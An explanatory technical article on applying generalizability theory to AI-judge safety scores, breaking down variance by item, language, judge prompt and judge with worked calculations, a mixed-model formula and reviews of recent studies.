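# Decomposing Variance in AI Judge Scores across Languages, Prompts, Judges and Items

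## AI judges, safety scores and generalizability theory

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score or classify another AI system's answers. Evaluators use AI judges when there is no answer key. Safety is a typical case, because no simple program can tell whether a reply about medicine doses would help someone hurt themselves. AI judges are now the dominant raters for such open-ended tasks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement. Generalizability theory is a branch of measurement statistics that splits the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Its founders developed it in the 1960s for tests and ratings of people. Evaluators can use it to estimate how much an AI judge's safety score reflects the answers themselves, and how much it reflects the choice of judge, the wording of the judge's instructions, the language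 of the text and the requests included in the test.

### How a safety score comes about

The evaluator sends each of a list of test requests, many written to draw out a harmful reply, to the *system under test*, the AI system whose safety is in question. Each request and its answer form one *item*. Software then pastes the item into a *judge prompt*, which contains the instruction, a rubric for what counts as unsafe, and the required reply format. The judge returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, or sometimes a number on a scale. The evaluator counts each unsafe verdict as 1 and each safe one as 0, then reports the average over all items as the unsafe rate.

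The *content language* is the language of the request and the answer, and the *instruction language* is the language of the judge prompt. They can differ, as when an English rubric precedes a Hindi conversation. A translated item counts as the same item here, so a change in its verdict comes from the language or the translation, not from a new answer.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, follows this pattern. It covers 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used 141 of its items, with answers from four chatbots, and found a safe rate of 94%. The judges disagreed mostly about the few borderline cases. When so few answers count as unsafe, changing a few verdicts can greatly change the unsafe rate.

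### The same answers, four unsafe rates

Suppose a developer collects a chatbot's answers to 200 risky requests once and has that set scored four times. Judge A scores the answers in English and flags 16 as unsafe (8%). Judge B, using the same judge prompt, flags 28 (14%). The developer then rephrases the question from "Is this answer safe?" to "Does this answer break any of the rules?", without changing the rules, and judge A flags 22 (11%). When a translator puts the requests and answers into Hindi and judge A scores them under the original prompt, it flags 10 (5%).

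A careful report would give a confidence interval for the 8%. The usual 95% interval treats the 200 items as a random sample of all the requests the developer might have used, and for 16 flags in 200 it runs from about 4% to 12%. Judge B's 14% lies outside it. If the developer collected 2,000 items and 8% were flagged, the interval would shrink to roughly 7% to 9%. If the other rates stayed the same, those for the reworded prompt and the Hindi text would then fall outside it too. Adding items makes the estimate of judge A's rate for one prompt wording in English more precise, but gives no information about judge B.

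In Messing's simulations, fewer of the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value as the number of items grows, because adding items does not reduce the variance from judges and wordings. Data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, showed the same pattern. In Messing's safety and political-ideology data, the usual standard error (about a quarter of the interval's width) was 53 to 70% smaller than one that also accounted for the rest of the set-up. Of the ten benchmarks Messing surveyed, some reported an interval over items, but none separated out the variance due to prompt wording.

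Running the same judge again does very little to make its scores more reliable. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, built an artificial data set in which three models scored 120 short texts by learners of English, under four wordings of one rubric, five times each. Each combination of model and wording gave similar scores from run to run, with Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect) between .91 and .94. But when the choice of model and wording counted as error, the share of signal in a single rating fell to .74, even just for ranking the texts. Kishore set the variances in advance, so the example shows the mechanism but doesn't estimate the size of the gap for real judges.

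### Essays, topics and raters

Examiners faced this problem long before AI. Brennan explains it in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, a teaching text from the US National Council on Measurement in Education. In his example, an invented investigator, Mary Smith, wants to measure how well people write. Each person writes on several topics, and several raters mark every essay. A low mark may mean that the person writes badly, that the topic was hard, or that the rater was strict. It may also mean that this person had nothing to say on this topic, or that this rater dislikes this person's style.

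Classical test theory, the older and simpler account of test scores, combines all sources of error into one term: score = signal + error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, see this as the model's main limitation, because an analyst cannot then separate the sources. Generalizability theory gives them separate terms: score = signal + error from the topic + error from the rater + errors from particular combinations.

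In Smith's study, people are the *object of measurement*, which is whatever the scores should tell apart or describe. Topics and raters are *facets*, or sources of variation in the measurement conditions. The object of measurement is not a facet, as Shavelson and Webb (1981) point out in *Generalizability Theory*. Smith wants to find differences between people, so those differences do not count as error. To learn how large the errors are, Smith runs a *G study* (generalizability study). She collects marks from a sample of people, topics and raters, and estimates a *variance component* for each source, which is the part of a single mark's variance due to that source. Brennan gives made-up results for this study.

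| Source | Variance component | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | Real differences in writing (the signal) |
| Topics | 0.06 | Some topics are harder than others |
| Raters | 0.02 | Some raters are stricter than others |
| People × topics | 0.15 | The order of the people changes with the topic |
| People × raters | 0.04 | The order of the people changes with the rater |
| Topics × raters | 0.00 | Raters are stricter on some topics than on others |
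| Remainder | 0.12 | Three-way combinations and unexplained variation |

The components add up to 0.64, so well under half of the variance in a single mark is signal. The raters' row measures differences in *severity*, a rater's general tendency to mark strictly or leniently, which are small here. More of the variance comes from people doing well on one topic and badly on another.

A *D study*, or decision study, uses these components to project the error of an untried design. With three topics and two raters, Brennan's figures give a *generalizability coefficient* of .74, which is the share of variance that is signal when only the rank order of the people matters. If Smith doubles the number of topics, the classical formula for lengthening a test predicts .85 because it assumes that all error shrinks as the test grows. The D study gives .82 because extra topics don't reduce the error from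 raters disagreeing about people. With two raters, the coefficient could not rise above about .93 however many topics Smith added. A safety benchmark with thousands of items and a single judge has the same kind of limit.

If the marks themselves matter as well as their order, differences in topic difficulty and rater strictness also count as error. The corresponding share, the *dependability coefficient*, is .68 for Smith's original design. Safety evaluators often need this stricter standard, because a judge that is equally harsh on every system doesn't change their ranking but can push any of them over a maximum permitted unsafe rate.

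### Which other scores would have served as well

Shavelson and Webb quote the 1972 book that set out the theory in full, which describes the score behind a decision as "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". Smith would have accepted other topics and other raters. The *universe of generalization* is the full set of conditions a conclusion should cover, and the *universe score* is the average score the object would receive over that set. For a chatbot, the universe score might be its unsafe rate averaged over all acceptable judges, wordings, languages and requests. Nobody can collect all those verdicts, so the evaluator generalizes from a sample.

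Investigators have to decide what "acceptable" means because they cannot derive it from the statistics. Lee and Harris stress that what counts as error is also a matter of definition, which the investigator controls. For judge prompts, Kishore usefully treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion to the rubric as a different instrument, so its disagreement with the original no longer counts as wording error. A universe score is also only an average, so if every acceptable judge overlooks the same kind of harm, the score will not reflect that harm. Scores can then be consistent but wrong, like the readings in Stanford AIMS Lab's example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

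A facet is *random* if the levels in the study stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only levels that the conclusion covers. In Brennan's example, Smith's colleague Jones plans to use the same three topics every time and therefore treats topics as fixed. This raises the coefficient from .74 to .88 on the same data, but Jones can no longer draw conclusions about other topics.

This choice is debatable for AI judges. Messing's model treats judges as fixed, arguing that evaluators pick them deliberately and seldom care about a wider population of models, although Messing's intervals do allow for new judges. Kishore accepts either choice, as long as evaluators state which claim they are making. Kishore also notes that companies update proprietary models without notice. That weakens the case for treating judges as fixed, because a safety rate that holds only for one named judge may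 no longer hold after the company changes the model.

A study's design limits which sources of variance it can separate. Two facets are *crossed* if every level of one is paired with every level of the other. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides, describes a clinical examination in which the same two experts rated every student at each of five stations. Raters are *nested* in another facet if each rater is paired with only one level of it. The slides cite a study of the TOEFL English test in which every pairing of an examinee with a writing task had its own raters. Such a design cannot separate a rater's severity from that rater's reaction to the particular essay. A benchmark that used one specialist judge for each language would have a similar problem, because a high unsafe rate in Hindi could come from the Hindi text or from the Hindi judge.

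The most common design in AI evaluation is cruder still, with one judge applying one judge prompt to text in one language. The NCME slides call a single level of a facet "the problem of one": the analyst cannot estimate that facet's variance, and the resulting reliability figures are biased. The variance is still in the scores, so if this judge happens to score an answer lower than other judges would, the low score looks like a real difference in quality. For the same reason, a study that varies its judges but keeps all its text in English can estimate the variance due to judges but not the variance due to language.

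### From examinations to AI judges

The statistical tools are older than the theory. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, names Ronald Fisher, Cyril Burt, Cyril Hoyt, Robert Ebel and E. F. Lindquist among those whose work between 1920 and 1955 influenced the theory. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam wrote its core as technical reports in 1960 and 1961, then revised them into three journal articles, each with a different first author. In one of these, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) called the theory "a liberalization of reliability theory". Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended it to measurements with two facets, such as Smith's topics and raters. They also described the purpose of a G study much as people do now, saying that its variance components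 help an investigator design an efficient procedure for a particular decision.

*The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) credits Rajaratnam, who died in 1963, alongside Cronbach, Gleser and Nanda. Most researchers date the field from that book, according to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020), though Brennan and Liao date it from around 1960 and allow that one could argue for the 1920s. Current papers on AI judges routinely cite the 1972 book together with Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

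Generalizability theory came to AI evaluation through educational testing. Researchers had already applied it to older essay-scoring software when *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared how humans and LLMs rated test-takers' writing on a high-stakes exam in Chinese as a second language. Messing's April 2026 paper applied the theory to AI judges that score the answers of other AI systems.

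By September a disagreement had appeared over the object of measurement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats the system under test as the object. It argues that earlier applications, including Messing's, treated the item as the object and so assessed annotation quality, when a benchmark has to compare systems. This description fits Messing only loosely, since Messing's projections concern the average over items. The distinction still matters, because differences between items are signal when sorting answers into safe and unsafe but a source of error when estimating a system's overall rate. The same set of verdicts can therefore be dependable for one purpose and poor for the other.

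Kishore's tutorial followed in November, with prompts, models and repeated runs as facets. Kishore's statistical model has no term for language, and neither does Messing's or the one in *Ask Which, Not How Good*.

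## A score model with items, languages, judge prompts and judges

To measure the effect of language alongside the other sources, an evaluator needs a model with four facets: item, content language, judge prompt and judge. Brennan writes an essay mark as an overall mean plus seven effects, for people, topics, raters and their combinations. The same construction with items (*i*), languages (*l*), judge prompts (*p*) and judges (*j*) has fifteen effects:

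$$X_{ilpj} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_l + \nu_p + \nu_j + \nu_{il} + \nu_{ip} + \nu_{ij} + \nu_{lp} + \nu_{lj} + \nu_{pj} + \nu_{ilp} + \nu_{ilj} + \nu_{ipj} + \nu_{lpj} + \nu_{ilpj,e}$$

*X* is one verdict, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and μ is the average verdict over the universe of items, languages, judge prompts and judges. Each ν is a deviation from that average. There are four main effects, six two-way interactions and four three-way interactions. The last term combines the four-way interaction with residual noise, *e*.

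Suppose that 10% of all verdicts are unsafe. One borderline answer about medicine doses gets an unsafe verdict 60% of the time, averaged over all languages, judge prompts and judges, so its item effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = +0.50. Judge B is a little strict and flags 14% of all answers, so its effect is +0.04. Adding both effects to the mean predicts that judge B will flag this answer 64% of the time. If the actual figure is 90%, the item-by-judge effect for this pair is 0.90 − 0.64 = +0.26. Every other interaction is likewise what remains after subtracting the mean and all the simpler effects.

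The model assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single verdict is the sum of fifteen variance components, one for each effect.

### What the terms mean for a safety score

| Term | What a large component means |
|---|---|
| Item | Some answers draw many more unsafe verdicts than others |
| Language | Verdicts are stricter in some languages, across all items |
| Judge prompt | Some wordings produce more unsafe verdicts overall |
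| Judge | Some judges are stricter overall |
| Item × language | Particular answers look worse in one language than in another |
| Item × judge prompt | Rewording the instruction changes the verdict on particular answers |
| Item × judge | Judges disagree about which answers are unsafe |
| Language × judge prompt | A wording that is strict on English text is lenient on Hindi text |
| Language × judge | One judge is more lenient in Hindi and another is not |
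| Judge prompt × judge | The same rewording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient |

The three-way terms describe narrower cases, such as a judge that misses the threat in one answer only when it reads the Hindi version. Messing found two such terms statistically detectable but too small to matter, and so leaves three-way terms out of the model and lets a general error term absorb them. Both involved temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) and neither involved language, so the finding is weak support for dropping three-way terms from a multilingual model.

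An evaluator who collects one verdict per combination of item, language, judge prompt and judge cannot separate the four-way interaction from noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, crossed 300 writers with two tasks, six language models that convert an essay to numbers and four methods for turning those numbers into a mark. That gave 14,400 marks, one per combination, and the analysis treated the four-way interaction as residual.

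The residual grows as the analyst leaves more interactions out of the model. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits only main effects for brand, language, AI provider and prompt to scores of how favourably chatbots describe brands. The paper rightly warns against calling its residual "pure repeat noise", because the residual also contains every interaction.

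Repeated runs can separate noise from the four-way interaction. For a safe-or-unsafe verdict, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the noise variance of one run as *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of an unsafe verdict for that combination. The variance is greatest, at 0.25, when the judge flags an answer in half of its runs, and zero when the verdict never changes. But repeats give no information about the other facets. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot with 20 responses in which the judge gave identical scores on both runs. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a bad judge that repeated its scores would have had the same coefficient. Both runs also used the same rubric wording, so they could not reveal any variance due to wording.

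### Telling answers apart or rating a system

The equation does not determine which components are signal and which are error. That depends on the object of measurement.

Suppose a company uses an AI judge to pick out a chatbot's unsafe answers for human review. The answer is the object of measurement, and the item component is signal because the company wants to find differences between answers. Every interaction that includes the item is error, since it changes which answers look worst. The main effects of language, judge prompt and judge, and the interactions among those three, raise or lower all the answers' scores together, so they don't affect the order of the answers. They still count as error if the company reviews every answer above a set score.

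Now suppose a regulator wants to know the same chatbot's unsafe rate. The target is the mean, μ, and all fifteen variance components are error. Item variance is now sampling error, because a different list of requests would have produced a somewhat different rate. Since no component is signal, a generalizability coefficient has no meaning here, and the useful result is a standard error for the rate.

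Comparing several systems requires one more step. An item is a request together with an answer, so when several systems answer the same requests, the item effect contains three different things:

$$\nu_i = \nu_{\text{system}} + \nu_{\text{request}} + \nu_{\text{system} \times \text{request}}$$

Only the first of these is signal in a comparison of systems. Messing's 141 safety items came from 36 requests to four chatbots, so the item variance in that analysis includes real differences between the chatbots. The item-by-judge term splits in the same way, and one part of it is the system-by-judge term, which reflects some judges favouring some systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* centres its argument on this term because adding requests does not reduce it.

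Brennan describes the same change in the object of measurement in schools. The object is usually the pupil, but in evaluation studies it is often the class, and differences between pupils then add error to the class's average.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats the AI model as the object in a safety evaluation, with benchmarks and scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work) as facets. For five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds, the generalizability coefficient was only 0.25, though with so few models this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0 to 0.88). About 59% of the random variance came from the model-by-benchmark interaction, so a model that looked relatively safe on one benchmark often did not on another.

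*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that a judge that is equally harsh on every system does not distort comparisons between them, but its harshness still counts as judge variance in a breakdown of absolute scores. Such a breakdown can therefore overstate how much the choice of judge would affect a comparison.

### Translated answers and fresh answers

To include language in a study, evaluators can either translate a fixed set of answers or put the requests to the system in each language and collect fresh answers. The language term means something different in each case.

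Translating the same answers into each language holds the system's behaviour constant, so any shift in the average verdict comes from the judge's reaction to the language or from the translation. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used this design with requests and answers in 23 languages, produced by professional translators and checked by people. Four prompted AI judges scored the same content on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages.

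With fresh answers, the language term also includes real differences in how the system behaves. In the earlier example, judge A flagged 8% of the chatbot's English answers, and 5% of the same answers after translation into Hindi. Suppose the developer now puts the 200 requests to the chatbot in Hindi, and judge A flags 8% of the new answers. These answers are probably worse than the English ones, even though the rates are equal, because translation into Hindi lowered judge A's rate by three points. If that shift applies equally to the new answers, judge A would have flagged about 11% of them in English. This difference can't be seen from the fresh answers alone, because the judge's leniency in Hindi cancels out the chatbot's worse behaviour.

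Data in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) show how much real differences in quality can add to the language term. The judges scored texts in 27 languages, including translations. About three quarters of the translations were the output of translation systems, all from one data set, and their quality varied from language to language. The rest were human-written references of consistently high quality. Language accounted for 32.5% of the variation in translation scores with the systems' output included and 3.0% without it. Removing that output also changed the mix of languages, so quality may not explain the whole drop.

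A system given equivalent requests in different languages may not write equivalent answers. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical specifications. They report that a judge's coherence rankings of the models in Estonian and Hungarian were almost unrelated. They attribute this to the judge, but acknowledge that the conversations may also have differed in ways their checks missed. The reported mismatch in rankings fits poorly with their table of average scores, which puts the models in the same order in both languages except for the bottom two.

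Researchers who need fresh answers can check the judge separately. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares the AI judge's scores with two people's annotations of 300 answers, 30 in each of its ten languages. Researchers can also translate the fresh answers into English and judge them all in that language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) does this and compares the results with scores for the untranslated answers. The two sets of scores were close for languages with plenty of training data but differed slightly for Zulu, possibly because the translation had lost information. Translating everything into English removes the judge's reaction to other languages but makes the score depend on the translator.

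### Translation errors and the item-by-language term

Translated answers carry a similar risk. A translator may soften an insult, miss a double meaning or make a set of instructions clearer than the original. Each change alters the verdict on one item in one language, so it adds to the item-by-language component. A tendency that runs through a whole translation, such as an overly formal tone, adds to the language main effect instead.

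With a single translation of each item, the analyst cannot tell a flawed translation from a judge that responds differently to a good one. In Zhou and colleagues' data, language-by-item interaction accounted for 18.8% of the variance in centred scores, which would include the effect of any flaws in individual translations. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could commission a second independent translation of some items and see how often the verdict changes between versions. A cheaper check is to translate the text back and compare it with the original, as the human-rights researchers did for their scenarios. In Zulu, fewer of the original words survived, but the meaning stayed fairly close. However, an error found this way may have arisen in the back-translation.

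Each language also includes different varieties. Solano-Flores (2006), in *Language, Dialect, and Register*, reviewed research on testing pupils who were still learning English. He concluded that dialect, such as local or standard English, affects the dependability of scores as much as language does. A Spanish translation likewise represents one variety of Spanish, and its effect may not carry over to the others.

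### The language of the judge's instructions

So far "language" has meant content language. In this model the instruction language is part of the judge-prompt facet, so an English rubric and its Hindi translation are two different judge prompts. If the evaluator always matches the instruction language to the content language, the analyst cannot separate their effects.

Zhou and colleagues matched the rubric's language to the content language for their prompted judges, so the score differences may come from the translated rubric as well as the translated answers. They also tested four reward models, which are trained to output a score without reading a rubric. The reward models showed a similar pattern across languages, which suggests that content language accounts for at least part of the effect.

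Mehrabi and colleagues varied the instruction language while keeping the judged text the same. Translating the instructions from English into the language of the text raised the average score from one judge, Gemma 3, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It lowered the average from another, Aya Expanse, by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 in Yoruba. The averages from two Qwen judges fell by 0.20 and 0.10. In the score model, this is an interaction between judge prompt and judge, and the Yoruba result suggests that language is also involved.

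Two features of the study make these numbers less certain. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so poor translations might explain some of the large drops. Gemma's scores were also unusually low under the English baseline prompt but close to the other judges' scores under the other prompting strategies, so part of its rise may not be due to language.

Chung and Freienthal found that scores barely changed (by less than 0.05) when a native speaker translated their judge prompt into Estonian. They tested a different judge, GPT-5-mini, on one language, so the two results are compatible. The simplest way to study content language is to keep the instructions in one language throughout, though the language effect is then measured only for instructions in that language.

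### Which facets to treat as random

In practice, a facet can be treated as random if the evaluator would accept a replacement, such as another judge or another wording of the judge prompt.

MLCommons now scores its AILuminate benchmark with a single evaluator model that it trained. Treating that judge as fixed is reasonable if a published grade means only "the grade this evaluator gives". As with Jones's essay topics, the narrower claim has a higher generalizability coefficient. In Kishore's artificial data, the coefficient for an average over four wordings and three models rises from .93 to .98 when the models are fixed, because their disagreements about particular texts then count as signal instead of error. But the facets cannot all be fixed. Brennan points out that all error would then be zero by definition, and no measurement is that precise.

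Judge prompts are usually a random factor, because a team that deploys a judge settles on one wording but could have chosen many others with the same meaning. They are fixed when a standard prescribes the exact text. Treating wordings as random requires them all to measure the same thing, so a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Suppose one prompt asks whether an answer gives dangerous help, and another asks whether it gives dangerous help or fails to direct the user to a professional. The second prompt should flag more answers. Averaging their scores mixes two definitions of "unsafe", and adding more prompts of both kinds only estimates that mixture more precisely.

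Researchers disagree about which changes to a judge prompt count as harmless rewording, so the "prompt" components that two studies report can measure quite different things. Kishore's wordings vary the order of the rubric's descriptions, the role assigned to the judge and the output format. Messing requires the output format, rubric, amount of reasoning and scoring method to stay the same. By Messing's standard, several of the nine prompting strategies that Mehrabi and colleagues compared are separate designs, since some ask for step-by-step reasoning and others do not.

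Languages are fixed for a developer that supports six languages and wants a rate for those six. They are random if the languages in the study represent all those that users might write in. Treating them as random needs care because a random facet treats its levels as interchangeable draws, and Zhou and colleagues found that languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. A sample made up mostly of European languages would miss much of this variation. An evaluator could instead treat the amount of available text as a fixed difference between groups of languages, and the languages within each group as random.

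### One verdict and the average of many

A component's share of the variance in one verdict can be very different from its share of the error in an average. Brennan's rule for averages is to divide each component by the number of levels of every facet in its name, so the item-by-judge component is divided by the number of items times the number of judges, and the judge main effect only by the number of judges.

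The table applies this to an invented system with an unsafe rate of 10%. One judge scores 500 items in one language with one judge prompt, and the goal is to estimate the system's unsafe rate over the whole universe.

| Source | Component for one verdict | Share of one verdict's variance | Share of the error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.0400 | 44% | 4% |
| Item × judge | 0.0150 | 17% | 1% |
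| All other terms with an item, including noise | 0.0330 | 37% | 3% |
| Judge | 0.0010 | 1% | 46% |
| Language | 0.0004 | less than 1% | 18% |
| Judge prompt | 0.0002 | less than 1% | 9% |
| Interactions among language, judge prompt and judge | 0.0004 | less than 1% | 18% |

The judge main effect accounts for about 1% of the variance in one verdict but almost half of the error in the average, because averaging over 500 items divides every term that includes an item by 500 and leaves the last four rows unchanged. The standard error of the rate is 4.7 percentage points, while a formula that includes only item sampling would give about 1.3. With 5,000 items, the true standard error would still be 4.5 points.

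Readers therefore need to check which kind of share a study reports. Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance in the safety data to the judge panel. This is probably a share of the variance of the average, because run-to-run noise accounts for less than 0.5% in the same breakdown, yet Messing describes that noise as large for individual items. Mehrabi and colleagues attribute 8.7% of the variation among more than a million single scores to the judge, so the two percentages do not show that judges mattered five times as much in Messing's study.

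## Estimating the variance components

For a small, complete table of scores, estimating the variance components takes only averages, squares and subtraction.

### A G study worked by hand

Suppose three judges score the same four items for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge prompt and the language stay the same throughout.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
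| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.333 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.000 |
| Item 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.000 |
| Item 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.000 |
| Judge mean | 3.000 | 3.000 | 4.000 | 3.333 |

The item means differ from the grand mean of 3.333 by −2.000, −0.333, +0.667 and +1.667, and the squares of these deviations add up to 7.333. Each item mean is the average of three scores, so the *sum of squares* for items is 3 × 7.333 = 22. The four deviations must add up to zero, so only three are free to vary, which gives three *degrees of freedom*. Dividing 22 by 3 gives a *mean square* of 7.333. This equals the sum of the squared deviations only because the study has three judges and four items, which makes both the multiplier and the divisor 3.

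The judges' means differ from the grand mean by −0.333, −0.333 and +0.667. The squares of these differences sum to 0.667. Each judge's mean is the average of four scores, so we multiply by four to get a sum of squares of 2.667. Dividing by the two degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 1.333.

The residual is the part of a score that the item and judge means don't predict. For item 3 and judge B, the predicted score is 4.000 + 3.000 − 3.333 = 3.667. The judge gave a 3, so the residual is −0.667. The twelve squared residuals sum to 2, and dividing by the (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 0.333.

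The mean squares for items and judges also contain residual variation, so they are not variance components themselves. If all four items were equally harmful, their means would still differ a little, since each mean includes three residuals. The item means have a variance of 2.444. Residuals account for 0.111 of that (the residual variance of 0.333 divided by three judges), which leaves 2.333 for real differences between items. Judge C's high scores don't affect the variance of the item means, because judge C scored every item and so raised all four means equally.

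The *expected mean square* expresses this as a formula. It is the average value a mean square would take if the evaluator repeated the study many times with new items and new judges.

| Source | Mean square | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 7.333 | residual + 3 × item component | (7.333 − 0.333) / 3 = 2.333 |
| Judges | 1.333 | residual + 4 × judge component | (1.333 − 0.333) / 4 = 0.250 |
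| Residual | 0.333 | residual | 0.333 |

The *method of moments* sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variance components. The three components add up to 2.917, of which items make up 80%, judges 9% and the residual 11%. For a single judge's score, the generalizability coefficient is 2.333 / (2.333 + 0.333) = .875 and the dependability coefficient is 2.333 / 2.917 = .80.

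The residual here includes item-by-judge disagreement and noise. It also includes an effect of the scale's upper limit, because the means predict a score of 5.667 from judge C on item 4, and the maximum is 5.

The judge component of 0.25 estimates how much severity varies among all the judges that these three represent. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on reducing judge bias, uses a formula for the variance among only the judges in a given pool. That formula divides by the number of judges rather than by that number minus one, and would give 0.167 on these data.

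### Why eta squared is not a variance component

Many studies of AI evaluation report *eta squared* (η²), which is the sum of squares for one source divided by the total sum of squares. In the example, the total is 26.667, and η² is 82.5% for items, 10.0% for judges and 7.5% for the residual. The variance component shares, in the same order, are 80.0%, 8.6% and 11.4%.

The two sets of figures differ partly because a sum of squares contains residual variation. Even if the three judges were equally severe, their sum of squares would average 0.667. The figures also differ because η² depends on how many items and judges the study included. The next table shows η², calculated from the expected sums of squares, for studies of different sizes with the same three components as the example.

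| Items | Judges | η² for judges | Judges' share of the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 20 | 8.4% | 8.6% |

The judges vary equally in both studies, but a reader comparing the second and third rows might conclude that judges mattered twice as much in one study as in the other.

*SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of how the test set-up changes model rankings on alignment benchmarks, bases its main comparison on raw η². It adds the shares for the prompt template, the decoding settings (which control how a model picks its words) and the number of worked examples in the prompt, then divides the sum by the share for the model. This ratio describes the configurations the study ran, and it would probably have been different with more templates or fewer models, even if templates and models varied just as much.

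Some researchers use omega squared (ω²) to remove the noise. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) chose it because of a small sample, and used it only to compare the factors with each other. The numerator of ω² is the source's sum of squares minus the product of its degrees of freedom and the residual mean square. The denominator is the total sum of squares plus the residual mean square. In the example, ω² for judges is (2.667 − 0.667) / 27 = 7.4%. It still depends on the size of the study, and would be 5.9% with 100 items and three judges.

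Both statistics can show which factors mattered in a particular data set, but they cannot replace variance components in a D study, where the evaluator has to divide an amount of variance by a new number of judges.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

A complete four-facet table has fifteen mean squares, one for each variance component. The same logic still applies, but the formulas grow longer because each mean square contains every interaction that involves its source. With *i* for items, *l* for languages, *p* for judge prompts and *j* for judges, the judge component is

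$$\hat\sigma^2_j = \frac{MS_j - MS_{ij} - MS_{lj} - MS_{pj} + MS_{ilj} + MS_{ipj} + MS_{lpj} - MS_{ilpj}}{n_i\, n_l\, n_p}$$

where *n* is the number of levels of each facet. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* estimated its components this way.

Most analysts now use software to fit a mixed model by *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML). Maximum likelihood finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, usually on the assumption that each kind of effect is normally distributed. Its ordinary form treats the estimated mean as the true mean, so it tends to underestimate variances. For example, the squared deviations of judge means of 3, 3 and 4 add up to 0.667. Ordinary maximum likelihood divides this by three to get 0.222, while dividing by the two degrees of freedom gives 0.333. REML makes the equivalent correction in more complicated models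 by using only differences between scores, which don't depend on the mean.

In the software package lme4, written for the statistical language R, the four-facet model is:

```
score ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|language) + (1|prompt) + (1|judge)
  + (1|item:language) + (1|item:prompt) + (1|item:judge)
  + (1|language:prompt) + (1|language:judge) + (1|prompt:judge)
  + (1|item:language:prompt) + (1|item:language:judge)
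  + (1|item:prompt:judge) + (1|language:prompt:judge)
```

The first `1` is the overall mean. The term `(1|item)` gives each item its own random deviation from that mean, and `(1|item:judge)` does the same for each item-judge pair. These are *crossed random effects*, because every score belongs to an item, a language, a judge prompt and a judge at once. The formula lists fourteen components, and the software reports the fifteenth as the residual. With repeated runs, the evaluator can also add `(1|item:language:prompt:judge)`.

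If the conclusion covers only the six languages tested, `language` replaces `(1|language)` in the formula, and the model estimates an average score for each one. Messing treats judges and temperature as fixed effects too, but keeps their interactions with items and wordings random. If several systems answered the same requests, `(1|system) + (1|request) + (1|system:request)` replaces `(1|item)`, and the interactions with items need splitting in the same way.

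REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares when the data are complete and balanced and none of the estimates is negative. In Kishore's artificial data set, the two methods agreed to three decimals. Mean squares are much faster to compute, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* used them to re-estimate its components for many sets of judges. The paper recommends REML for a single definitive fit.

### Missing and unparsable verdicts

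AI judges sometimes refuse to score an item, return nothing, or reply in a format the evaluator's software cannot read. These failures leave gaps in the table of scores, and the mean-square formulas above require a complete table. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), which implements the formulas for designs with two crossed factors, stops with an error if any combination has no score.

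Deleting incomplete rows and columns can discard a lot of data. In one part of *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a judge returned so many empty replies that the analysis lost that judge and 12 of the 50 items. The paper traces such replies to reasoning models whose output limit left only enough room for a score.

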